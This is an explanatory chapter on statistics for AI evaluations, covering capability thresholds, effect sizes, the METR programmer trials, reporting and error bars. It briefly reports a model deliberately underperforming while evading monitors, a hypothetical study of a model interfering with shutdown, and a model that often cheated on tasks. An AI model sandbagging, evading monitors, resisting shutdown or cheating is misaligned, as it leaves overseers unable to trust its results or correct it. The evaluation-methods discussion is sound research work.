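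OpenAI ran a positive control on its monitors by instructing GPT-6 Astra to evade them. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra could deliberately underperform without being detected. A lack of alerts from these monitors is therefore weak evidence that Astra never deliberately underperforms without being told to. OpenAI concludes that it needs ways to audit models beyond reading their written reasoning. Six days after releasing the model, it expanded the limitations section of the system card to say that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

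### Stating the assumptions

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, propose that regulators make developers publish and defend the assumptions behind their evaluations. A claim that an existing model lacks dangerous capabilities rests on at least three:

- the evaluators have considered all the relevant ways in which the model could cause harm
- the test tasks are good proxies for the dangerous ones
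- the evaluators have elicited the model's abilities adequately

The second assumption is more demanding than it looks, because failure on a proxy task is reassuring only if a model must be able to do the proxy task to do the dangerous one. A model might be bad at the standard laboratory method used in the test and still help an attacker find a different method.

Barnett and Thiergart think developers may be able to justify these assumptions for misuse by people, because experts can study what attackers know and do. They see no clear way to justify them for AI systems acting on their own, which might find ways to cause harm that no human has considered. Claims about future models require seven assumptions, including that warning signs will appear early enough for evaluators to catch them.

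They propose that outside experts review the justifications, and that development of high-risk systems stop unless the assumptions very probably hold. They also say that many of the assumptions cannot currently be well justified, so a regulator who adopted the whole proposal would probably have to halt frontier development at once. People who already favour a halt may welcome that, but others will make the same objection they made to the reversed null hypothesis, that nothing could pass.

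A regulator could instead require the list and the outside review, then weigh any gaps against the harm each mistake would cause. This would still be a large improvement, because outsiders can challenge an assumption much more easily once it is written down. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, already does some of this. It divides its argument that misalignment risk is low into eight numbered claims, one of them being that the company's threat modelling is sufficient. Its limitations include the possibility that models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

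### What developers mean by "cannot rule out"

Some developers' policies already reverse the burden of proof. In May 2025, Anthropic said its policy required stronger safeguards if a model reached a capability threshold, or if the company had "not yet determined" that the model was sufficiently far below it.

Anthropic had judged Claude Sonnet 3.7 to be far enough below the threshold at which a model could significantly help people with basic scientific training obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains why the company could not conclude the same about Claude Opus 4. Opus 4 did clearly better on some proxy tasks, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tested before. Anthropic had not determined whether Opus 4 crossed the threshold, but it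 "could not rule out the need" for its ASL-3 safeguards, which include classifiers that block help with weapons and measures to prevent theft of the model's weights.

Anthropic describes the decision as precautionary, but the wording of its own policy seems to have required the safeguards, because the company had not shown that the model was far enough below the threshold. Either way, "could not rule out" means that the evidence was inconclusive, not that Anthropic found Opus 4 to be dangerous.

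OpenAI similarly wrote that it had "decided to treat" the reasoning version of GPT-5 as having High capability in biology and chemistry. Here too, OpenAI reported a decision about safeguards without claiming that the model had crossed the threshold.

A year later, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in its unreleased model Astra. It tightened security and paused internal work with Astra that did not meet the new requirements. On 3 September, OpenAI said that Astra met the threshold. If it had waited for certainty, the model would have had weaker protection for up to four weeks. This is a good example of acting on an unsettled result, though one case cannot show how often such warnings turn out to be right.

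| | Claude Opus 4 | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Significantly helps people with basic training to make or use weapons | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected systems unaided, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal | Replaces the scarce experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons |
| Evidence | Proxy tasks and outside testers | Internal evaluations and expert assessments | Expert ratings, a planning exercise and automated biology tasks |
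| Conclusion | "Could not rule out" the need for safeguards | "Cannot rule out", later "meets" | "Does not cross" |
| Stated uncertainty | Still evaluating | Preliminary in August, a firm finding in September | "Some uncertainty" |
| Response | ASL-3 safeguards | Stricter security and monitoring | Wider biology safeguards than for weaker models |

These thresholds aren't numerical, so a confidence interval can't show that a model is below any of them. This matters most for Mythos 5.1, because only its conclusion, "does not cross", is that the model lacks a capability.

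Anthropic calls the skills in its two automated tests for this threshold "necessary but insufficient" signs of the ability to design new biological sequences or predict what they will do. Poor results would have been good evidence that Mythos 5.1 was below the threshold. But on both tests the model exceeded at least one of Anthropic's benchmarks for notable capability, so Anthropic relied heavily on human experts' assessments of the model.

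Those experts rated the model's help from 0 to 4, where 4 means the rare insights of a world-leading specialist. Two chemistry experts found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0. The biology experts' median score was 2. Nobody gave it a 4, but with only three chemists, that is very little evidence. Even if the three were a random sample, the 95% upper bound on the share of chemists who would give a 4 would be 63%.

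The experts' comments are more informative than their scores. The experts said the model rarely had new ideas and made errors that only specialists would catch. However, they mostly used the version without safety training, and Anthropic suspects that these weaknesses are more pronounced in that version. Anthropic saw similar weaknesses in the released model, but acknowledges that the difference between the two versions modestly reduces its confidence.

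The planning exercise pointed the other way. Five biologists, each working with an expert in language models, developed a defence against an engineered crop disease. The graders could not reliably tell the two teams with specialists from the three with generalists, and Anthropic agrees with the exercise's organisers that the generalists had largely overcome their lack of expertise. With only five teams, this conclusion is as uncertain as a claim of "no uplift" from a small trial, but if it is wrong, it errs on the side of caution. Anthropic also applied wider safeguards despite concluding that the model was below the threshold, so an error in that conclusion would do less harm.

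Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with Anthropic that the next model, Mythos 5.2, was also below this threshold, but asks what result would have put it above. In a similar exercise, graders estimated that people would need 15 working days to reproduce the teams' work without the model, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. Readers cannot tell whether an estimate of 30 days would have changed the conclusion.

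Anthropic could answer this before testing its next model. For example, it could commit to treating the threshold as crossed if any of ten independent specialists gives the model a 4. If none did, the upper bound would still be 26%, so the company would also have to decide whether that was low enough.

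## Reporting the size of an effect

A p-value does not measure the size of an effect, as the first section explained, so authors need to report the size separately. Suppose two models answer the same 100,000 questions, disagree on 12% of them, and score half a point apart. The standard error is 0.11 points, so the gap is 4.6 standard errors from zero and the p-value is about 0.000005. A reader who saw only the p-value might think one model was far better. With less data, the same p-value would require a much larger gap.

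| Questions | Gap that gives a p-value of 0.000005 |
|---|---|
| 500 | 6.9 points |
| 5,000 | 2.2 points |
| 100,000 | 0.5 points |

A company choosing between the models would care about a gap of 7 points but could usually ignore one of 0.5 points. The evaluators should report the gap as 0.5 points, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 0.7, and the p-value then adds very little.

### Why significant results from small studies are too large

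As shown earlier, significant estimates from 500 questions can average twice the true gap, because chance has inflated most of the estimates that reach significance. The exaggeration is larger in smaller studies.

The table shows what happens if the true gap between two models is 2 points and they disagree on 12% of questions. The figures for 100 questions are rough, because the models would disagree on only about 12 of them.

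| Questions | Smallest significant gap | Power | Average size of significant gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.8 points | 9% | 8.3 points |
| 500 | 3.0 | 25% | 4.0 |
| 2,350 | 1.4 | 80% | 2.2 |
| 10,000 | 0.7 | over 99% | 2.0 |

With 100 questions, every significant result is at least three times the size of the true gap, and about one in 16 favours the wrong model. Confidence intervals do not solve the problem, because only about two thirds of the 95% intervals for these significant results contain the true gap.

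Readers can't correct exactly for the exaggeration in significant estimates, because its size depends on the true effect. But they can multiply the standard error by 1.96 to find the smallest estimate that would have been significant. If that is larger than any effect they find plausible, a significant estimate is almost certainly exaggerated. Evaluators can avoid adding to this bias by publishing every estimate, whatever its p-value.

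### Points, ratios and odds ratios

The same result can also look larger or smaller depending on the scale used to report it. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models help novices with biology problems that can be solved at a computer. Ten participants without scientific backgrounds answered multiple-choice and written questions over two months, alternating between tasks with and without AI. Another 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, typically did one coding task each, with or without AI. Everyone could use the internet, and the longest tasks allowed up to 13 hours.

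According to the abstract, novices with AI were "4.16× more accurate", with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. The results section gives the accuracies as about 5% without AI and just over 17% with it, which is about 3.4 times as high. The 4.16 figure is an odds ratio. An accuracy of 5% means odds of 0.05/0.95, or 0.053, and 17% means odds of 0.205. The ratio of these odds is 3.9, and rounding in the two accuracies can account for the difference from 4.16.

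When success is rare, an odds ratio is close to the ratio of the success rates. As success becomes more common, the two move apart. If p is the success rate without AI, then

ratio of success rates = odds ratio / (1 − p + p × odds ratio).

The table applies this to an odds ratio of 4.16.

| Accuracy without AI | Accuracy with AI | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 4.0 | 3 points |
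| 5% | 18% | 3.6 | 13 |
| 20% | 51% | 2.5 | 31 |
| 50% | 81% | 1.6 | 31 |

Taken literally, "4.16 times more accurate" is slightly wrong for the first row and badly wrong for the last, where accuracy could at most double.

Statisticians have good reasons to use odds ratios in the analysis. The standard models for right-or-wrong answers produce them, and unlike ratios of rates, they don't depend on whether the evaluator counts successes or failures. In this study, right answers more than tripled, but wrong answers fell only from 95% to 83%, a reduction of about an eighth. Both descriptions are accurate, so an author could choose whichever sounded better.

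The choice of scale can also change which result looks most important. These are three of the study's comparisons:

| Task | Without AI | With AI | Difference | Ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.6 points | 5.4 | 7.1 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 30.9 | 4.0 | 6.1 |
| DNA fragment coding task | 16.7% | 77.8% | 61.1 | 4.7 | 17.5 |

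The coding task has the largest gain in points, and the virology test has the largest ratio. Zhang and colleagues mix the two scales. Their introduction calls the roughly fourfold rise on the pathogen test the most extreme case, although the other two tasks in the table have higher ratios.

The clearest summary gives both rates: "Access to AI models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to about 17%, a gain of 12 points." The word "points" matters because a 12% increase on 5% would give an accuracy of 5.6%. If we take the 5% as exact, the interval for the odds ratio corresponds to a gain of 7 to 22 points.

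Even 7 points would be a substantial gain from such a low starting point, so the study is good evidence of uplift on these tasks, whichever scale it uses. Its main weakness is that six of the eight benchmarks depend on the same ten people. The study also did not test hands-on skill, so it does not contradict the null result of the laboratory trial.

### Standardised effects

Most readers can judge the size of a difference in percentages or minutes, but they may not be able to judge a rise of 0.8 on a grader's 10-point scale. Researchers often convert such results to standard deviations. The most common measure, Cohen's d, is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of individual scores. Readers can compare these figures between studies only if the studies divide by the same kind of standard deviation.

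*The Deterministic Horizon* shows how far the wrong choice can inflate the result. The paper compares how well models solved puzzles by reasoning alone and with a program that searches for the solution. Each model was run three times in each condition, and the paper reports a d above 30 for every model. Psychologists conventionally call a d of 0.8 large.

GPT-4o, for example, solved 28.3% of the harder puzzles alone and 89.7% with the program. Its scores varied between runs by a standard deviation of about 1.5 points, and dividing the 61.4-point gain by that gives a d of about 40. But the three runs used the same puzzles at a temperature of zero, so they differed only because of small irregularities in the computing. Scoring each puzzle as solved or not gives a standard deviation across puzzles of about 38 points, and dividing by that gives a d of 1.6, which is still very large.

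The authors warn readers not to interpret their figure as a conventional effect size, and they explain why. It would have been better to leave it out, since anyone can understand a rise from 28% to 90%. (The claim about every model is also slightly wrong, because o3-mini's d comes to about 29.)

The same mistake can make a small effect look large. In the running example, model A leads model B by 2 points on 500 questions. The table again assumes that variation between runs makes up two thirds of the variance in the comparison.

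| Divide the 2-point gap by | Size | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of scores on single questions | 42 points | 0.05 |
| Standard deviation of a model's total score between runs | 0.9 | 2.2 |
| Standard error of the gap | 1.55 | 1.3 |

Only the first result is a conventional d. Dividing by the standard error gives the test statistic, which grows with the sample size. With 100,000 questions, the test statistic would be about 18, although the gap would still be 2 points.

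Even the right kind of standard deviation depends on who takes part. If a model raises everyone's score by one point, d is 1.0 in a group whose scores have a standard deviation of one point, and 0.5 in a more varied group with a standard deviation of two points. Authors who report d should also give the raw difference and the standard deviation they used.

### METR's trials of programmers

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI tools make programmers faster at their own work. METR recruited 16 developers who had spent an average of five years on the large software projects in the study. The developers listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. METR then decided at random whether they could use AI on each task.

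The developers completed 246 tasks, averaging two hours each, between February and June 2025, and METR paid them $150 an hour. When they could use AI, they mostly used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet in Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI features. METR also asked outside experts to forecast the result.

| | Change in time per task with AI |
|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economics experts | −39% |
| Forecast by 54 machine learning experts | −38% |
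| Developers' forecast before the tasks | −24% |
| Developers' estimate after the study | −20% |
| Measured result | +19% (95% interval +2% to +39%) |

The developers were slower with AI but still believed afterwards that it had made them faster. They predicted fairly well which tasks would take longest, so their error was mainly about the effect of AI.

The raw averages show a larger slowdown of 34%. Becker and colleagues say this is because the tasks done with AI happened to be slightly harder. Developers had expected those tasks to take 116 minutes on average without AI, compared with 106 for the others. This imbalance was not statistically significant (p = 0.28), but it was large enough to distort the result.

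The team corrected for it with a regression that predicts the logarithm of each task's time from the developer's forecast and whether AI was allowed. Logarithms suit this data because task times range from minutes to hours, and AI is more likely to change the time by a percentage than by a fixed number of minutes.

A percentage change in time differs from the corresponding percentage change in speed. A developer who takes 19% longer works 16% more slowly, and one who takes 18% less time works 22% faster. Becker and colleagues use "speedup" for the change in time and admit that this is "a mild abuse of language".

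METR's result only just reached statistical significance, so it could overstate the slowdown. If AI really made tasks take 10% longer, a trial this precise would find a significant slowdown about 23% of the time, and those significant estimates would average about 22%. But METR would probably have published a null result too, because it would still have contradicted every forecast. Selective publication is therefore less of a concern here than in most small studies.

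The interval mainly reflects variation between tasks. It became somewhat wider when the team also resampled the developers to account for chance in who took part. The team warns against generalising to other kinds of work, such as new projects or unfamiliar code, where AI may help more.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial.

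| Developers | Change in time with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, returning | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, new | −4% | −15% to +9% |

METR considers the later data unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and METR's cut in pay to $50 an hour probably led more to do so. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI. One described avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. Another finished none of the tasks for which METR had ruled out AI.

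METR thinks these problems probably make its estimates understate the true speed-up, because the missing developers and tasks are those for which people expected AI to help most. A confidence interval does not account for this bias, since it covers only chance variation among the tasks that developers submitted. Other problems have less predictable effects. For instance, some developers worked on something else while an AI agent was running and found it hard to say how long the original task had taken.

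METR's explanation depends on developers being able to recognise the tasks where AI helps most, and some evidence suggests they can. In the first trial, AI did not slow developers down on the tasks where they had forecast the largest gains. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the later data and estimated that AI reduced the time by 12% on tasks where developers had expected to save at least an hour, and by 5% on the rest.

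That comparison is only suggestive. TFD chose the one-hour cut-off after finding that higher cut-offs produced larger differences, and it gave no interval for the gap between 12% and 5%. TFD also roughly adjusted for the missing tasks and developers and got a speed-up of 20%, but it deliberately chose assumptions that favoured a large effect.

### Comparing a significant result with a non-significant one

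People have misread the later trial in opposite ways. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, says it left the original group's estimate "essentially unchanged", although the estimate went from tasks taking 19% longer with AI to taking 18% less time. *METR’s developer productivity research* (2026) describes posts that presented the update as evidence of an 18% productivity boost. The interval for the returning developers includes zero, and METR had warned that the data were unreliable.

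A more common mistake is to compare whether each result was statistically significant instead of testing whether the two results differ. The first trial found a significant slowdown and the second found no significant effect. A reader who makes this mistake might conclude that AI stopped slowing developers down, or that a non-significant result cannot show that anything changed.

Labels can mislead in both directions. Suppose evaluators test whether a safeguard reduces harmful answers on two models, and each estimate of the reduction has a standard error of 2.5 points. The standard error of the difference between the two estimates is √(2.5² + 2.5²), or about 3.5 points.

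| Reduction on one model | Reduction on the other | p-value for the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 6 points (p = 0.02) | 4 points (p = 0.11) | 0.57 |
| 4 points (p = 0.11) | −4 points (p = 0.11) | 0.02 |

The results in the first row are compatible with the safeguard having the same effect on both models, so it would be wrong to say that it works on one but not the other. In the second row, neither result is significant, but the two differ significantly from each other.

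METR's results are percentage changes. To compare them, a reader can convert them to ratios and take logarithms. A task that takes 19% longer has a ratio of 1.19, whose logarithm is 0.174. To recover the standard error from the published interval, the reader subtracts the logarithm of the lower end from that of the upper end and divides by 3.92 (twice 1.96). For the first trial, this is (0.329 − 0.020)/3.92, or 0.079.

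| Developers | Ratio of times | Logarithm | Standard error | p-value against no effect | p-value against the first trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 1.19 | 0.174 | 0.079 | 0.03 | |
| Late 2025, returning | 0.82 | −0.198 | 0.144 | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| Late 2025, new | 0.96 | −0.041 | 0.063 | 0.52 | 0.03 |

For the returning developers, the difference from the first trial is −0.372, with a standard error of √(0.079² + 0.144²), or 0.164. The difference is 2.3 standard errors from zero, so it is significant. The ratio of times fell by an estimated 31%, with a 95% interval from 5% to 50%. For the new developers, the ratio was 19% lower than in the first trial (2% to 34%).

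Neither later estimate differs significantly from zero, but both differ significantly from the first estimate. The later trial therefore provides some evidence that the effect of AI changed, but it doesn't establish that AI was saving time by late 2025.

This calculation is rough. It treats the estimates as independent, although ten people took part in both trials. If the same people tend to gain or lose from AI each time, the estimates would be positively correlated and the evidence of a change would be stronger than it looks. But the comparison with the new developers would no longer be significant if the first trial's interval were 13% wider, and resampling the developers widened that interval somewhat. METR has published the data from both trials, so someone could do the comparison properly by analysing the ten returning developers' results in each.

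A significant difference also doesn't show what caused it. The new developers worked on a more varied set of projects, some smaller and less mature, where AI may have helped more even in early 2025. The returning developers are a better test of whether newer tools made the difference, although their estimate is less precise. But the first result might have been unusually high by chance, in which case some of the change is a return to a more typical result. The missing tasks probably make the improvement look smaller than it is.

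The best way to compare two conditions is to put both in the same randomised experiment. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (METR, 2026) reports a pilot that did this. METR gave every participant the same task, making a program for training AI models run faster, and randomly assigned them to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of about 1.8 times. Participants couldn't hold back tasks, because METR chose the only one. However, the result covers only one task, and it compares two AI models with each other, so it can't show how much faster either is than working without AI.

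## Writing the report and judging someone else's

Most people will see only an evaluation report's abstract, a chart or somebody else's headline, so each sentence of the report has to be accurate even when read alone.

### The order of a sound report

A report is easiest to check if it follows the order in which the evaluators did the work. The table outlines such a report for the invented shutdown study, using the earlier results in which the model refused some of the tasks.

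| Part | What the shutdown study would report |
|---|---|
| Prediction | The model interferes with shutdown more often when it faces replacement than when it faces a pause. The smallest effect of interest is 5 points. |
| Plan and departures | We registered the plan before the main runs. After seeing the results, we added one analysis that leaves out refusals. |
| Estimate with interval | The model interfered in 30 of 400 runs (7.5%) when facing replacement and 12 of 400 (3.0%) when facing a pause, a gap of 4.5 points (95% interval 1.4 to 7.8). |
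| Verdict | Undecided. The threat of replacement increased interference, but the increase could be smaller or larger than 5 points. |
| Exploratory findings | With refusals left out, the gap was 5.0 points (1.8 to 8.5). |
| What we did not test | Other models, or runs of more than 50 tool calls. |

If the report gives the verdict on the registered hypothesis before the exploratory result, someone who stops reading after the verdict will still have the answer to the registered question. If the exploratory result came first, that reader would think the study had supported its hypothesis. The abstract needs at least the prediction, the estimate with its interval, and the verdict.

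*What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's innovation department (ISED), recommends that evaluators also name the kind of use the test represents, give the exact model and settings, and disclose any relationship with the developer. Readers need this information to judge the evaluation's relevance and bias.

Some details are too dangerous to publish, such as methods that get past a model's safeguards. ISED suggests sharing these only with trusted bodies and telling the public how the evaluators built and checked their dataset. Evaluators can nearly always publish the estimate and its interval, because a success rate does not help an attacker much.

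### Four faults in one paragraph

Suppose a developer tests a safeguard meant to stop a model from helping people make weapons. According to the plan, the safeguard is worth its cost if it reduces harmful answers by at least 3 percentage points and lowers accuracy on ordinary questions by less than 3. The first draft of the results reads:

> The safeguard was highly effective at reducing harmful answers (p < 0.000001). It had no effect on accuracy on ordinary questions (p = 0.20). As expected, it worked especially well on chemistry prompts (p = 0.02). These results show that the safeguard protects the public from misuse.

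Each sentence has a different fault. Here is a better version:

> The safeguard reduced harmful answers from 6.0% to 4.5% on 4,000 prompts, a fall of 1.5 points (95% interval 0.9 to 2.1). This is less than the 3 points that would justify using it. Accuracy on 500 ordinary questions was 76% with the safeguard and 78% without it. The interval runs from a loss of 5 points to a gain of 1, so we do not know whether the loss is under our 3-point limit. In an unplanned comparison of 12 topics, harmful answers fell most on chemistry prompts, by 4.7 points compared with 1.2 on the rest. We have not tested this on new prompts. All the prompts were direct requests, so the results do not show how well the safeguard works against people who try to get around it.

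The draft called the safeguard "highly effective" because the p-value was tiny, but the p-value was tiny mainly because the test used so many prompts. The effect is real but too small to justify the safeguard. The new version gives both rates, the difference between them and the standard set in the plan, and leaves out the p-value.

The draft's claim of "no effect" on ordinary questions was wrong. The test was not significant, but its interval includes a loss of 5 points. If a company believed the draft, it could lose more accuracy than it was willing to accept.

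Nobody had predicted the chemistry result, so "as expected" was false. If the safeguard worked equally well on all 12 topics, and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one p-value of 0.02 or lower would be about 22%. The new version says how many topics the developer compared and that the comparison was unplanned.

The draft's last sentence made a claim about the public, but the developer had tested only direct requests. Anyone determined to misuse the model would probably try other approaches after a refusal. The new version states this limit beside the results, where readers are more likely to see it than in a separate limitations section.

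### Wording for negligible, undecided and important effects

The table uses models A and B, which again disagree on 12% of questions. The smallest effect of interest is 3 points.

| Gap and 95% interval | Wording that fits | Wording to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 (−0.6 to +1.4), 5,000 questions | "The difference in accuracy is less than 3 points, too small to affect our choice." | "The models are equally accurate." |
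| 2.0 (−1.0 to +5.0), 500 questions | "A scored 2 points higher, but the data are compatible with anything from a 1-point lead for B to a 5-point lead for A." | "The models perform comparably." |
| 2.0 (+0.5 to +3.5), 2,000 questions | "A is more accurate, but perhaps not by enough to matter." | "A is significantly better." |
| 5.0 (+3.6 to +6.4), 2,350 questions | "A is more accurate by an estimated 5 points, and the whole interval is above the 3 points that would justify switching." | "A is vastly better (p < 0.0001)." |

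"Comparable", "on a par" and "no loss" are all claims of equivalence, so authors should use them only when they have set a margin and the data support equivalence within that margin. "A trend towards significance" is misleading because it implies that more data would have made the result significant.

Undecided results can also come from disagreement about how to score a test. METR (2026) estimated the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. The model often cheated, and the estimate depended heavily on how METR counted those attempts.

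| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range that METR considers reliable |

METR published all three estimates and said it was especially uncertain about the measurement. If it had reported only the first row, readers would have thought the true figure was probably below 40 hours. The interval in that row covers chance variation under one scoring rule, but not the possibility that another rule is better.

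### METR's choice of headline

METR's first trial of programmers found that they took 19% longer when they could use AI but believed afterwards that it had saved them time. METR expected many people to see only the main chart, so it needed a title that summarised the result. It describes choosing between "AI Slows Down Developers" and "Developers Overestimate Speedup".

The evidence for the overestimate was stronger than the evidence for the slowdown. On the logarithmic scale used earlier, the measured result was 2.2 standard errors from no effect and about 5 from the 20% saving that developers reported (ignoring the uncertainty in their average estimate). METR also expected the overestimate to apply in more settings than the slowdown.

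METR still decided to put the slowdown in the title. It was confident in the measurement, and the other title would have left out the slowdown, since people can overestimate a speed-up even when they really are faster. The slowdown was also in some tension with METR's earlier research, which had found that AI agents could complete increasingly long tasks. METR worried that it would mislead people if it played down the slowdown because of its own views about AI and those views were wrong.

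METR added context to the title and subtitle, including the developers' experience, the size of their projects, and the number of people and tasks. It did this to discourage overgeneralisation, because many readers had taken the earlier research to be about all tasks when it covered only software tasks that a program could score.

METR had good reasons for including the slowdown, but the present tense makes "AI Slows Down Developers" a claim about AI in general. The later trial, with newer tools, did not find a slowdown. "AI slowed these developers down" would have stayed true whatever later tools could do. Both findings would also fit in one title, such as "Developers took 19% longer with AI but thought it had made them faster".

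### Error bars

An error bar is a line on a chart that shows the uncertainty in an estimate. Many charts show one standard error on either side of the estimate, a range that captures the true value only about 68% of the time. Arawjo writes in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* that people read these bars as almost certain to contain the true value. A 95% interval is about twice as wide.

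The difference matters most when readers check whether two bars overlap. The table shows the p-value for two models whose bars just touch, assuming the models answered different questions and their scores have equal standard errors.

| What the bars show | Gap, in standard errors of one score | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| One standard error | 2.0 | 0.16 |
| 95% interval | 3.9 | 0.006 |

A gap between one-standard-error bars does not establish a significant difference, and an overlap between 95% intervals does not rule one out. ISED gets the second point wrong. In its example, two models score 83 and 87 out of 100, and it says that because their intervals overlap, there might be no statistical reason to think one is better. That conclusion is right for 100 questions (p = 0.43), but the reasoning fails on larger tests. If the models scored 830 and 870 on separate sets of 1,000 questions, their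 95% intervals would still overlap (80.5% to 85.2% and 84.8% to 88.9%), but the p-value would be 0.012.

The overlap is even more misleading when both models answer the same questions. With 2,350 shared questions, A's 95% interval would run from about 76.3% to 79.7% and B's from 74.3% to 77.7%. Nearly half of each interval overlaps the other, but the p-value for the gap is 0.005. Pairing makes the estimate of the gap more precise, and separate error bars cannot show this. The best chart for a comparison shows the gap with its confidence interval.

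A label should also specify which kinds of variation the error bars include. Arawjo found that Anthropic described some of its bars as "computed by bootstrap sampling within problems" without giving a confidence level. If Anthropic resampled only the model's answers to each problem, the bars would be too short for a claim about the model's general ability. A clear label would be "95% interval, including variation between runs and between questions".

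Arawjo's other examples come from an informal look at charts that developers and evaluators had recently published, so they do not show how common each practice is.

| Organisation | What Arawjo found |
|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Accuracy plus or minus a standard error |
| Scale AI | Plus-or-minus figures with no explanation, called a "range" on the full leaderboard |
| Epoch AI | Standard errors, labelled as such in only two views of an interactive chart |
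| METR | 95% intervals, clearly labelled but drawn so faintly that they are hard to see |

Arawjo found only one report, METR's, that used 95% intervals. Arawjo still welcomes the error bars in the others, because many developers publish scores with no measure of uncertainty.

Academic papers have the same problem. According to Arawjo, a review by Bean and colleagues found that only 16% of 445 benchmark papers ran any statistical tests. That figure also includes papers that gave uncertainty estimates without a test, so the share that ran tests may be lower. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems with AI evaluations, notes that the reviewers chose the 445 papers from 46,114 published between 2018 and 2024, and that the low percentage does not mean all the reported differences are noise. The review may also have missed benchmarks that companies released without peer review, and practice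 may have improved since 2024.

Even with 95% bars, people tend to treat values just inside the end as possible and values just outside it as impossible. When the bars sit on top of solid columns, people also tend to think values inside the column are likelier than those above it. Arawjo therefore suggests a "smudge plot", which is solid across the 95% interval and fades out towards the ends of the 99.9% interval. The plot adapts a design by Correll and Gleicher, whose experiments found that people drew more accurate conclusions from fading bars. This is a sensible improvement for single scores, but it doesn't solve the problem with pairing.

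### What official guidance asks for

Several governments now publish voluntary guidance on evaluations. NIST announced a draft called AI 800-2 in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* on 30 January 2026 and asked for comments by 31 March. It does not appear to have published a final version by early December.

*Best Practice*, by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, builds on that draft. The network represents nine countries and the European Union, and completed the document in July 2026, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

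Both documents tell evaluators to begin by defining what they want to measure and why. Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, reports that the NIST draft asks them to document how they will use the results. The network asks them to define the capability precisely before they run anything. This is useful, but no result could contradict a purpose such as "to compare the models' hacking skills". The network's practices do not ask for a prediction or for the smallest effect that would matter.

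Pre-registration appears only in the network's glossary, which calls it best practice for AI evaluations. The entry describes it as reviewing and approving the experiments and draft reports of the results before the evaluators get the model ready for testing. This is close to the earlier advice to write the conclusions first. Pre-registration belongs among the main practices, where evaluators would be more likely to see it.

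The network firmly advises evaluators to avoid bias from pilots by using two to five questions for exploration, 70–80% of the questions for improving the prompt and settings, and the remaining 20–30% for the final result. With a 500-question benchmark, that leaves 100 to 150 questions for the final test, which would raise the minimum detectable effect for models A and B from 4.3 points to between 8 and 10. The network adds in a footnote that the percentages are a rule of thumb and that the number of questions matters more. Most evaluators comparing models should keep far more of their questions for the final test.

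All the guidance calls for some measure of uncertainty. The NIST draft recommends confidence intervals or standard errors, and the network also accepts credible intervals. ISED is stricter and recommends confidence intervals in almost all evaluations. Its definition of a confidence interval is slightly inaccurate: the range of scores to expect if evaluators repeated the test with similar questions. The score from a repeat test would fall inside the original 95% interval only about 83% of the time, because the second score would also vary by chance.

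*Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by researchers at Princeton, quotes the draft as distinguishing variation in a model's answers from variation in the choice of questions. The researchers want evaluators to report the results for each task as well. An agent that averages 70% might fail the same 30% of tasks every time, or it might fail unpredictably on any task. A company could avoid giving the agent tasks it always fails, but it would have to check all of the agent's work if the failures were unpredictable.

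Null results get much less attention. The network puts the interpretation of results outside the scope of its document, and neither its practices nor the ISED post explains what to do when a result is not significant. A developer could follow both, publish a wide interval that includes zero, and still write that a model gives "no uplift". It would help to add a rule that evaluators who say an effect is absent or small should state how large an effect their data rule out.

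The network's document also leaves out studies of human uplift and tests of how models tend to behave, which have produced most of the disputed null results. For uplift studies, it refers readers to RAND's suggestions for evaluating general-purpose AI (GPAI), *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025). RAND groups these suggestions into design, implementation, execution and documentation, and wrote them partly for companies that must evaluate their models under the EU's AI Act.

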